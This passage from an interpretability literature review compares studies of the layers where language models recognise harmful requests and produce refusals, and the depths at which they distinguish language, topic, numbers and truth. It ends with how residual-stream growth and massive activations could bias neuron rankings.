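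These experiments distinguish between positions in the prompt, not layers, but they affect how to read the layer counts. Without a chat template, the request ends at the final position. A template adds tokens after the request, and the final position then mainly reflects what the model is about to do. In these prompts, the layer counts could therefore miss neurons that respond to harm at the end of the request.

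### Recognition and writing in 18 pairs of models

In October 2026, Weng and colleagues measured the abilities to recognise harm and to produce a refusal, layer by layer, in 18 base models and their instruct versions. They treated each layer's attention output and MLP output as a separate contribution to the residual stream.

To measure recognition, they trained a probe on each contribution to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. They also trained probes on the stream just before and just after each contribution, to see whether adding the contribution made the two groups easier to separate.

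Averaged over layers, probes did better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the gap was widest in early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream made harmful prompts easier to separate, mostly in early layers. Adding the MLP output changed little or made separation slightly worse. MLP outputs do contain information about harm, but apparently the residual stream already contains it before the MLP runs.

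Measuring how much a layer pushes towards refusal takes more steps. Weng and colleagues chose a set of tokens typical of refusals and a set typical of compliance. They then took the stream h at some intermediate point, applied the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix to it, and computed a refusal evidence score:

RES(h) = log( sum of exp(logit) over refusal tokens ) − log( sum of exp(logit) over compliance tokens )

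The refusal writing score of a contribution is the change in this quantity when the model adds the contribution to the stream. With h, h' and h_next as the streams before attention, before the MLP and after the MLP,

RWS(attention) = RES(h') − RES(h)

RWS(MLP) = RES(h_next) − RES(h')

An MLP that pushed towards refusal on every prompt would score highly without distinguishing anything. Weng and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones:

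gap = mean RWS on harmful prompts − mean RWS on harmless prompts

Suppose each set has a single token, "I" for refusal and "Here" for compliance. On a harmful prompt, an MLP raises the logit of "I" from 2 to 5 and lowers the logit of "Here" from 3 to 2. RES rises from 2 − 3 = −1 to 5 − 2 = 3, so the writing score is 4. On a harmless prompt, the same MLP raises RES from −1 to −0.5, which gives a score of 0.5 and a gap of 3.5 between the two scores.

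Summed over layers, the gap was larger for MLPs than for attention in all 18 instruct models, and the largest positive gaps were near the end of the network. So recognition of harm showed up mainly in early attention, and the push towards refusal showed up mainly in late MLPs.

Like a direct effect, this score measures what a layer contributes to the output words. Weng and colleagues tested whether the two stages are linked by swapping the outputs of middle attention layers between paired harmful and harmless prompts, which shifted the final refusal evidence. They then held some later MLPs at their original values and measured how much of the shift disappeared. As a control, they did the same with attention in those layers.

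| Model | Attention swapped | Later layers held | Shift removed, MLPs held | Shift removed, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | L10 to L17 | L22 and L23 | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | L16 to L19 | L20 to L23 | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | L24 to L28 | L32 to L35 | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative figure means that the shift grew. In all three models, the later MLPs carried more of the effect than attention in the same layers. These MLPs were at relative depths of 0.57 to 0.74, just short of the final quarter of the layers. The selection rule favoured earlier layers because it took the first sustained run of refusal writing after the swapped attention. In a related test, holding a random set of later MLPs fixed also removed between 30% and 84% of the shift, so several groups of MLPs can pass the signal on.

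### What post-training changes

Herring and colleagues attribute late-layer concentration to pretraining because their base models show it too. Weng and colleagues' comparison of base and instruct models tests that explanation with a different measure. For each model, they added up the positive MLP gaps and calculated the share from the last quarter of the layers. The median share was 23.0% in base models, slightly less than the 25% an even spread would give. It was 63.9% in instruct models and 66.1% in models trained to reason before answering.

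By contrast, probes already separated harmful from harmless prompts in base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this separation. Refusal writing by MLPs increased in all 18 pairs, but by attention in only 12. This evidence suggests that models learn to recognise harm in pretraining, mainly in their early layers, and that post-training supplies most of the push towards refusal in late layers.

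Yet at least 72.5% of the selected refusal neurons in the two base models that Herring and colleagues counted were in the last quarter of the layers. The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Herring and colleagues' method counts neurons whose activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, regardless of what those neurons write. A base model continues a question about a crime with different words from a question about baking, so the activations of late neurons that promote those words will differ too. These neurons affect the refusal writing score only if they change the balance between refusal and compliance words. The score also sums the strength of whole MLPs instead of counting individual neurons. Late neurons in a base model can therefore respond differently to harmful prompts without producing any refusal.

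Base models' MLPs wrote refusal words hardly more than arbitrary ones, so the 23% doesn't mean that these models have a refusal mechanism spread evenly over their layers. Weng and colleagues compared the MLPs' positive writing for refusal words with that for 16 matched control vocabularies. The ratio was 1.10 in base models and 4.20 in instruct models. Base models' MLPs also cancelled much of their own effect, with 0.78 units of negative writing for each positive unit, compared with 0.32 after post-training. Since the base models had little for post-training to move, it built most of the selective push towards refusal, and in the standard chat format it did so in the late layers.

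The score is biased towards late layers because it reads every stream as though it were the final one. A middle layer may prepare a refusal in a form that later layers turn into words, and the score doesn't count that layer's contribution. This bias can't by itself explain the rise to 64%, because it also applies to base models, where the last quarter's share was no more than an even spread would give. But the score only shows where the model writes refusal words, so it can't rule out an earlier decision to refuse.

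The choice of words seems to matter less. Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis on three instruct models with three other vocabularies, two of them drawn from the models' own refusals and answers. With the original vocabulary included, this gave 12 combinations of model and vocabulary. The largest positive MLP gap was in the last layer in 11 of them, and MLP writing was stronger in the instruct model than in the base model in all 12.

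The input matters much more. In the main comparison, the instruct models received a chat template and the base models didn't, so the two differed in their final token as well as their weights. Weng and colleagues checked this by giving both versions of six models exactly the same plain-text input:

| Model | Last quarter's share, base | Last quarter's share, instruct | Peak depth, base | Peak depth, instruct |
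|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4% | 22.6% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.5% | 79.4% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.7% | 21.5% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.5% | 43.2% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.3% | 60.8% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.3% | 15.3% | 0.13 | 0.62 |

Net MLP writing still increased in all six pairs, but the share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two, and the median share across the six went from 29% to 33%. So the increase in net MLP writing is well supported, but most of the shift towards late layers may depend on the chat format.

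In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its chat template, MLP writing peaked in the last layer, L31, for at least three of the four vocabularies. With plain text, the peak was at L18. The weights were identical, so the depth at which this model writes refusals depends on the prompt format as well as the weights.

The plain-text test also has a weakness, because instruct models learn to refuse in the chat format and may process other formats unusually. If so, the late peak still comes from post-training but appears mainly under the conditions the model was trained for. Either way, the results don't support the view that late refusal writing comes from pretraining, but they leave open whether the late activation differences do. Scoring what the 200 selected neurons write, on the same inputs in both versions of Llama-3.2-1B, would show how many are related to refusing.

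How much refusal the MLPs write also depends on the position in the text. In six Qwen models that can reason before answering, Weng and colleagues could decode harmfulness throughout the reasoning text. But a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through it, the MLPs wrote little refusal, even in the late layers. Just before the first word of the answer, their summed gap rose to a median of 16.8, compared with 13.9 at the same point with reasoning switched off.

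### Evidence for the middle layers

The harmfulness signal appears to influence refusal most around the middle of the network. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) computed the direction from harmless to harmful prompts at every layer of four instruct models and measured how much it affected refusal. The most influential layer was at a relative depth of 0.44 to 0.54 in each model: L13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, L19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, L14 of 32 in Phi-4-mini and L17 of 40 in Mistral Small 3.2.

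They then traced which attention and MLP blocks had built up the direction by that point. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions. The ones they identified were in L4 to L11 of Gemma 2 2B, L12 to L18 of Qwen3-4B, L9 and L13 of Phi-4-mini, and L8 and L11 of Mistral Small. In both Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small, one attention block 7 to 10 layers before the chosen layer contributed more than many closer blocks, so later blocks must have left its contribution largely intact.

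This looks like the early and middle attention that Weng and colleagues describe, and the MLP results fit their account too. The MLPs that Siu and colleagues examined tended to write in the refusal direction on both harmful and harmless prompts, while attention wrote selectively on harmful ones. But Siu and colleagues traced only blocks before the most influential layer, so they couldn't have found late MLPs. Although their search for that layer covered the whole network, a layer's influence depends partly on how many later layers can process its output. A middle layer can therefore have the most influence even if later layers write the refusal.

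Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested three layers of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to harmful content, then measured how much removing them changed the model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 5. The score changed by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. These features seem to become important between a fifth and half of the way through the model, and to still be important about three-quarters of the way through.

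At L31, though, removing it also affected the model's answers to questions about its own instructions, which had nothing to do with harmful content, and changed the wording of refusals from first-person statements to impersonal warnings. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that this layer encodes the language of refusing more than the category of the request. They used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category and one model, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. At L9, for instance, there may be a small effect or none.

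### A middle stage and a late stage in one model

These studies examine one stage at a time. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, followed both stages in Sarvam-30B, a model trained for English and Indian languages. All but the first of its 19 layers are mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token passes through 6 of 128 small MLPs called experts.

The harmfulness direction separated refused requests from answered ones best at layer 9, exactly halfway through the model, though the separation was weak even there. At layer 11, the direction was nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages. The model therefore seems to represent harm in a form shared across languages in its middle layers.

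The change in the residual stream that accompanied an actual refusal was almost perpendicular to this direction at every layer. Its length grew steadily, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan report the raw length, so part of this growth could reflect the growing size of the stream.

Attribution scores are better evidence for the late stage, because they estimate effects on the refusal word. A gradient-based method assigned nearly all the attribution to L18, the last layer. The experts in L18 scored 9.5 towards refusal and the attention scored −8.9, against refusal, so the two largely cancelled. A second method, based on direct effects, also found that the experts in L14 to L16 pushed towards refusal. Both methods found effects in the last layer, but their results differ on how much the layers just before it contribute.

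Kompella and Mahajan tested where the decision to refuse is made by strengthening the harm signal at different layers on harmful requests that the model had answered. This restored refusal in 80% to 93% of cases at L5 to L10, but in only 47% at L12 and 29% at L14. By this test, the decision was largely settled around L11 or L12, well before the layer that contributed most to the refusal. However, the signal had to be strengthened at every generated token. Strengthening it for a single forward pass had no lasting effect, and the refusal words it favoured had lost their advantage by the last layer. In this model, going from recognising harm to refusing takes many tokens, so counting layers at one position may miss part of the process.

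The language results show how different the two stages can be. For each layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harmfulness, then compared the lists for English and the Indian languages. The average overlap (shared experts divided by all experts on either list) was 0.43 at L11 and 0.03 at L18. Someone who looked only at the last layer could conclude that harm is language-specific in this model, although its middle layers respond to harmful content similarly across languages.

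A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed part of the same pattern. Its strongest push towards refusal came in L47, the last of its 48 layers, and attention in L40 pushed equally hard against it. Qwen3-30B-A3B isn't a reasoning model, so it couldn't be used to test whether refusal builds up over many tokens.

### Evidence for the late layers

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method changes where refusal happens. They trained each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to imitate good answers, to imitate good answers with added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, or to learn from pairs of better and worse answers. They then swapped the residual stream between harmful and harmless prompts at each layer. In all nine trained models, the effect on refusal peaked in late layers.

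Swapping the whole residual stream should have its largest effect in late layers, so how the effect changes across layers is more informative than where it peaks. In Llama trained on good answers or on pairs of answers, the effect was lowest at layer 12 and then rose gradually, which suggests that many layers in the second half contribute.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested individual MLPs and attention heads. Some late MLPs had large effects, such as L31 in Llama after training with written reasoning (0.90 on a normalised scale) and L32 in Qwen after training on pairs (0.48). But the search covered only the five layers with the largest effects in the first test, so late units were bound to dominate, just as early and middle units were in the search by Siu and colleagues. Neither search shows how refusal-related units are distributed over the whole network.

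Nguyen and colleagues also measured the refusal direction's length relative to the size of the stream. After training without written reasoning, this relative length peaked in L22 to L27 in Llama and L22 to L30 in Qwen, then declined. They call these middle layers, but the layers' relative depths are 0.71 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.63 to 0.86 in Qwen. After training with written reasoning, the relative length rose gradually with no sharp peak. In Gemma trained on pairs, it was greatest in late layers. By this measure, the training method does affect depth, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts doesn't always keep growing to the end.

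For Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two architectures in the layer counts, the causal studies contradict each other. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, included its base and instruct versions among six small models, along with the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, the other architecture in the counts. They replaced a layer's activations on a harmful prompt with those from a matched harmless prompt. Writing P for a probability distribution over the next token, they computed

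effect = distance(P harmful, P harmless) − distance(P patched, P harmless)

where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The effect is positive if the swap brings the output closer to that of the harmless prompt. It was near zero in the middle layers, clearly positive in late layers and negative in the last layer, in base and instruct models alike. When they swapped attention and MLP outputs separately, the late effects came mainly from MLPs.

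By contrast, in Chaudhury's copying experiment the effect of tuning appeared around layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, with little in the late layers. Some of the 80 answer pairs tested helpfulness and others harmlessness, so refusal was at most part of that effect.

The last-layer results provide a check on both experiments. If Ganguli and Moraffah replaced the entire stream there, as they describe, the output would be exactly that of the harmless prompt, and the effect would be as large as possible. They report a negative effect in all six models, so the intervention probably differed from the description. In Chaudhury's experiment, copying the tuned model's entire stream after the last layer would make the base model's preferences almost identical to the tuned model's. A small effect there implies either that the copying was incomplete or that the two models' preferences on these pairs hardly differed.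 If the preferences hardly differed, the large effect at L8 would come from mixing two models halfway through, and wouldn't show where the tuned model stores anything.

Chaudhury also used a regression to predict the effect of copying from the distance between the two models' activations. Only L8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative, so a larger distance went with a smaller gain. Chaudhury doesn't explain why. Ganguli and Moraffah's measure includes every change in the next-word prediction, so differences in topic count as much as differences in refusal. Their tests of "neurons" used small blocks of numbers in the MLP output rather than MLP neurons, and in most models the late layers didn't stand out significantly at that scale. Neither study settles where Llama-3.2-1B recognises harm or produces a refusal.

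### One depth or many

The table gives relative depths where the layers are known. The first four rows concern the harmfulness signal, and the rest concern the refusal or the output as a whole.

| Model | Measure | Unit | Depth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 base and instruct models | Gain in decodability of harm | Attention output | Mainly early layers |
| Four instruct models, 2B to 24B | Influence of the harmful–harmless direction | Residual stream | 0.44 to 0.54 |
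| Sarvam-30B | Separation along the harmfulness direction | Residual stream | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Ablation at three layers | Autoencoder features | Clear at 0.49 and 0.76, near zero at 0.22 |
| 18 instruct models | Refusal writing score | MLP output | 64% in the last quarter (median) |
| Sarvam-30B | Gradient attribution | Expert and attention outputs | 1.00 |
| Nine trained versions of three models | Total effect | Residual stream | Late layers |
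| Six models, 1B to 7B | Total effect | MLP output | Late layers, negative in the last |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Effect of copying from the tuned model | Residual stream | 0.53 |

Models recognise harm in early or middle layers by every measure researchers use, including the scale-free ranking of neurons in *Tripwire*, which peaked well before the final layers. They usually produce refusal words in late layers, though some instruct models on plain text do not. The refusal counts of Herring and colleagues therefore more plausibly describe the output stage than how a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

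Refusal may also not depend on any single layer, if several layers can each do the same job. Siu and colleagues found that no block was indispensable to the refusal direction's effect while all the others were available. Some blocks became critical only after redundant ones were removed one by one. The final selection, 28% to 48% of the earlier blocks, reproduced 88% to 101% of the full effect. The blocks left out had almost no effect by themselves in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, but they had a partial effect in Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small, so they seem to carry some backup signal in those two models.

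A model's redundancy can depend on how it was trained. In Gemma-2-9B trained on good answers or on pairs of answers, Nguyen and colleagues found that all the late units they tested had similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47. After training with written reasoning, the same model relied on a few MLPs, some of which worked against refusal. The ranking of units in the version trained on pairs was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.39 when they resampled the prompts. If many units contribute about equally, which ones rank highest may depend more on the sample of prompts than on the model.

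## Language, topic and other contrasts beyond the first three

Herring and colleagues' claim assumes that agreement, capitals and refusal are representative of content in general. All three contrasts require the model to predict a different next word on each side, which many other contrasts don't. Researchers have looked for the depth at which models distinguish several others, from the language of a text to which of two numbers is larger. The studies below don't rank neurons by activation difference, so they can't directly confirm or refute the layer counts, but they show how much depth varies with content.

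### Language identity

Language is a hard case because one study places it late in the network and another early. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making models answer in a chosen language, examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguishes 32 languages. To find language-specific neurons, it runs the model on 10 million tokens of text per language, records how often each neuron is active in each language, and computes the entropy of those frequencies. Entropy is low when a few languages account for most of a neuron's activity. For example, a neuron active on 20% of Polish tokens and 0.1% of tokens in every other language has low entropy, while one active on 20% of tokens in every language has the highest possible entropy.

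The low-entropy neurons are mostly in L24 to L28 of the model's 32 layers, at relative depths of 0.77 to 0.90. The score depends on how often a neuron is active, not how strongly, so large activations alone don't give a neuron low entropy. This makes the score better evidence for a late location than a ranking by raw difference, although the peak comes just before the last three layers. Probes identify the language with over 99% accuracy from L14 on, a relative depth of 0.45.

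The opposite result comes from de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*. They studied XLM-R, a 12-layer model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Their test uses three sentences. X might be "The train is late", A "My sister plays chess", and B the German translation of A. The model passes if X is closer to A than to B:

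score(A, B, X) = 1 if d(X, A) < d(X, B), otherwise 0

Here d is the cosine distance between sentence vectors, each the average of the sentence's token vectors at one layer. A and B mean the same thing, so only language should make one of them closer to X. A chance score is 0.5. Across 630 language pairs, with about 100,000 triplets each, the score was highest in the lower layers, fell with depth, and rose again in the last layer. Early in training, the score was high in most layers, and it became concentrated at the two ends of the network only later.

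The choice of measure could explain much of the conflict. Cosine distance depends on all 768 numbers in a sentence vector, so the ABX score falls if other differences between sentences grow, even when a probe can still identify the language perfectly from a single direction. The same model could therefore have high probe accuracy and a low ABX score in its upper layers.

Model type is harder to assess, because neither study applied its measure to the other's kind of model. XLM-R uses the whole sentence at every position, while Llama uses only the text up to that position. But this difference doesn't explain why language discrimination rises again in XLM-R's last layer.

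The need to produce words in a particular language explains it. Both studies used ordinary text, in which a model reading Polish must also predict Polish words, so neither separates the input language from the output language. Translation can separate them, because the target language can change while the word to translate stays the same. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the features representing the target language lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the network, but that ablating the earlier of these features changed the output more. Fierro and colleagues' results on multilingual recall also suggest a late output stage.

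Models probably register the input language early and favour words of the output language late. *CLaS-Bench* could switch Llama's output language by adding a vector of length 1 in early layers, but needed longer vectors in later layers. This doesn't settle the matter, because the difference may only reflect the growth of the residual stream, which makes a vector of fixed length relatively smaller in later layers. A better test would rank neurons on English questions that request answers in different languages, and again on questions in different languages that all request an English answer.

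### Topic

Topic is closer to what "content" usually means. Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, measured it by the number of dimensions that a model's activations occupy, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates.

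Amin used 32 prompts on each of eight topics, including mathematics, law and sports, and recorded activations at the last token. Amin then added whole topics in sequence, measured how quickly the participation ratio grew, and subtracted the growth for random sets of prompts of the same sizes. The result is positive if the prompts on each topic vary in directions in which prompts on other topics vary little. Amin compared it with results for shuffled topic labels, but the layer counts have no such control.

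In four Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the topic effect exceeded this null at every layer. It grew from about 0.03 at the embedding to between 0.08 and 0.10 in late layers. Some of the effect could come from the last word of the prompt, since some topics had more varied endings than others. Amin repeated the analysis with the same number of distinct final tokens in every topic. This control removed the whole effect at the embedding and 65% to 100% of it in the first three layers, but only 5% to 15% in late layers.

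The late topic structure therefore isn't mainly a by-product of how varied the final words are. This makes it somewhat less likely that the endings of Herring and colleagues' prompts produced their late-layer concentration, although the control matched only the number of different endings, not the words themselves. Small prompt sets are still risky. In an earlier run with eight prompts per topic, the arithmetic prompts ended in only two different words. The effect at the embedding was 0.62 when the topics were added alphabetically, with arithmetic first, but about 0.1 or less when averaged over many orders. The layer counts also use eight prompts per side.

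Amin's results support a gradual increase with depth more than a concentration in the last few layers. When Amin removed the differences between the topics' average activations in Pythia-2.8B, a probe could no longer identify the topic, but the effect stayed above its null at 28 of 33 levels, counting the embedding. The topics therefore differ in how activations vary across their prompts as well as in their averages, but the layer counts use only the averages and can miss differences in variation. Amin didn't test whether the model uses either kind of difference.

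### Comparing numbers

The clearest counterexample to the claim that models always tell content apart in their final layers comes from a causal study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model completes prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". An attention head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. Six neurons in the layer 14 MLP then respond to particular ranges of the two numbers or compare them within a limited range. Six more neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a signal for which number is larger. The comparison therefore happens at relative depths of 0.52 to 0.56.

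When Hindupur and colleagues copied activations from the prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied signal therefore carried the fact that the first number was larger, not the number 60. Holding the 12 neurons at their original values made this kind of copying much less effective. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs these neurons, since other pathways in the model might replace them.

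All 12 neurons act at the second number, before the final position, so a ranking like Herring and colleagues' would miss them, though it might still find later neurons that respond to the result. With three numbers, the position of the largest one was present at the last token in layer 20, a relative depth of 0.74, after an attention head had brought it there.

An older result on GPT-2 Small places a similar comparison in much later layers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises it as follows. The model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" using the MLPs in L8 to L11, the last four of its 12 layers, which raise the scores of years after 32 at the final position. The two models differ in size and age, but their tasks differ too. Qwen's prompt contains both numbers, so the model can finish the comparison early, whereas GPT-2's prompt contains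 only one, which the model must compare with every possible next token as part of choosing one.

### Truth, emotion and semantic roles

How early a model separates true from false statements depends on the kind of statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the activations at the full stop that ends each statement. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were almost perfect from L4, a relative depth of 0.13. But from L4 to L10 the same probes got negated statements backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. They had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country match, regardless of "not". Probes trained on the simple statements did not work on negated ones until the middle layers. Statements that required arithmetic,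 or counting across five or six cities, became separable much later.

These results measure decodability, but studies of individual neurons also found the most important ones after the early layers. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) ranked MLP units by how accurately their activations indicated the correct answer, and the top 0.01% were all in the middle and final layers. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false tests, the neurons that mattered most were between the early layers and the last three.

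The best layers for detecting emotion also depend on the distinction being tested. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a table still set for two after a death, and compared them with 96 neutral scenes. In six models, including the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, probes separated the two groups perfectly in early layers. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed worked best in middle to late layers. The causal evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) points to attention in the middle layers.

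Venkatesh (2026, *Negative Before Positive*) tested the instruct versions of both architectures from the layer counts, along with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Swapping activations from good news into a neutral message had its largest effect at 53% to 66% of the model's depth. For bad news, Venkatesh reports a peak at 14% to 27%, but this may be an artefact. Bad news lowers the score, so if Venkatesh took the highest value rather than the largest absolute value, the reported peak would be at a layer where the swap had almost no effect.

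Depth can vary even within one family of contrasts, such as semantic roles (for example, the destination of a delivery or the instrument used for it). *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) compared prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the" and "The courier delivered the package with the". In Pythia-1B, the circuit for the beneficiary of an action combined early attention, many MLPs and late layers, while the circuit for time relied more on middle to late layers. The circuits for different roles shared few components.

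In much smaller models, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found that neurons separated roles more clearly with depth, which resembles the layer counts. But ablating the neurons that respond selectively to the agent, the one who performs the action, made predictions worse in the smaller of these models and better in the larger ones.

### Depths compared, and a fairer sample

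The relative depths below are approximate, because some studies report a range of layers without exact numbers.

| Contrast | Model | Measure | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Neurons active in few languages | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Language | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probe accuracy above 99% | From 0.45 |
| Language | XLM-R | ABX score | Lower layers, with a rise in the last |
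| Topic | Four Pythia models | Growth in dimensions | Every layer, strongest late |
| Larger of two numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Swaps and frozen neurons | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Years after a given year | GPT-2 Small | Causal circuit, MLPs | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| Truth of simple statements | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probe accuracy | From 0.13, but middle layers with negation |
| Emotional or neutral | Six models, 1B to 9B | Probe accuracy | Early layers |
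| Good or neutral news | Three models, 1B to 3B | Swapped residual stream | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| Semantic roles | Pythia-1B | Attribution scores | Early to late, depending on the role |

Late layers matter for several of these contrasts, but number comparison shows that a model can make a distinction near its middle layers and use it later. The third premise is therefore false if it means that models distinguish all content at the same depth as the three original contrasts. It could still be true of the narrower pattern Herring and colleagues measured, because none of these studies ranks raw activation differences at the final position.

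Adding more tasks like the original three wouldn't settle that. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that the circuits for most pairs of tasks overlapped little, so a result for one task is weak evidence about another. A fair sample would include properties visible in single words, such as the input language, and properties the model has to work out, such as which number is larger. It would also include both contrasts that change the next word and contrasts that don't. In some prompts the property should be clear well before the end, as it is in the number prompts, and in others only at the last word. Each contrast would need matched final tokens, a run with shuffled labels, and enough prompts to vary the wording. Researchers would also have to apply the same measure to every contrast in the same models, at earlier positions as well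 as the last. Otherwise, the table's differences in depth could come from the method as easily as from the content.

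## Explanation from measurement: activations may be larger in late layers

The layer counts for agreement, capital cities and refusal may look alike for a reason unrelated to content. If neurons in late layers simply take larger values, a ranking by raw activation difference will favour them for any contrast, even one between two random halves of the same set of prompts. The argument for this explanation has five steps:

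1. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the stream gets longer with depth.
2. To change a longer stream by the same proportion, a late layer has to add a longer vector.
3. Late layers do add longer vectors.
4. They do this at least partly through larger neuron activations, and not only through larger output weights.
5. Larger activations give larger differences between group averages, and so higher ranks.

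The fourth step is the hardest to establish, because each layer rescales its input before using it.

### How fast the residual stream grows

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, give a simple derivation of the growth. Suppose each of L contributions to the stream is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The squared length of their sum is

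‖h_1 + … + h_L‖² = (sum of all ‖h_i‖²) + 2 × (sum of h_i · h_j over all pairs)

Suppose the residual stream is the sum of L vectors, each of length 1 and pointing in a random direction. Its squared length is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, which is L, plus the dot products between different vectors. Those dot products average zero, so the expected squared length is L and the stream's length is about √L. The length is therefore about 2 after four contributions and about 4 after 16. The next layer would then have to add a vector of length 4 to overwrite what the stream already holds.

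Real contributions aren't independent. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that a layer's output often points partly in the same direction as the stream, since the stream is its input. If all the contributions pointed the same way, the length would be L instead of √L. Only contributions that consistently opposed the stream could stop it from growing.

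The residual stream also grows faster if late layers compensate for its growth by writing larger outputs. If every attention and MLP output is 30% as long as the current stream and at right angles to it, each one lengthens the stream by a factor of √1.09. After the 32 outputs of a 16-layer model, the stream is about four times as long as the embedding.

Measurements confirm that the stream's length grows with depth, but not that the growth follows a square root. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed, but by only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, which normalises its layers' outputs as well as their inputs. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that the length stayed roughly stable for three quarters of the depth and then rose sharply, whereas square-root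 growth would be steepest at the start.

Rapid growth in the stream's length in late layers supports the third step. If the stream doubles in length over the last quarter of the layers, the vectors added there must have lengths that sum to at least the stream's length at the start of that quarter. Nearly all the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-3B are also in the last quarter, although that model belongs to an earlier generation than Qwen3. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the outputs of attention and MLPs grew more slowly than the stream, except in the last few layers, where they grew faster.

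*The Tell-Tale Norm* reports that features associated with reasoning became much more active in the same late layers of Qwen3, and interprets this as a distinct late stage of reasoning. But features computed from a residual stream with a larger norm would tend to have larger activations anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the increase reflects a change in function or only in size.

### Massive activations

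A stream's length can be misleading because one coordinate may account for most of it. If 2,048 coordinates all have size 1, the length is about 45. Raising one of them to 1,000 and leaving the rest unchanged increases the length to about 1,001.

Values like this are common and are called massive activations, usually defined as activations larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes them as nearly constant across inputs and concentrated at one token, usually the first. Attention heads often attend to this token when no other position is useful.

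The first token can therefore dominate an average over positions. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that the stream's length at the first position peaked at 310 times the usual size at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and at 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. Leaving out that token doesn't always help. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found massive activations at every token in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The largest values also differ between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that they rise gradually to 30–40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B but are around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

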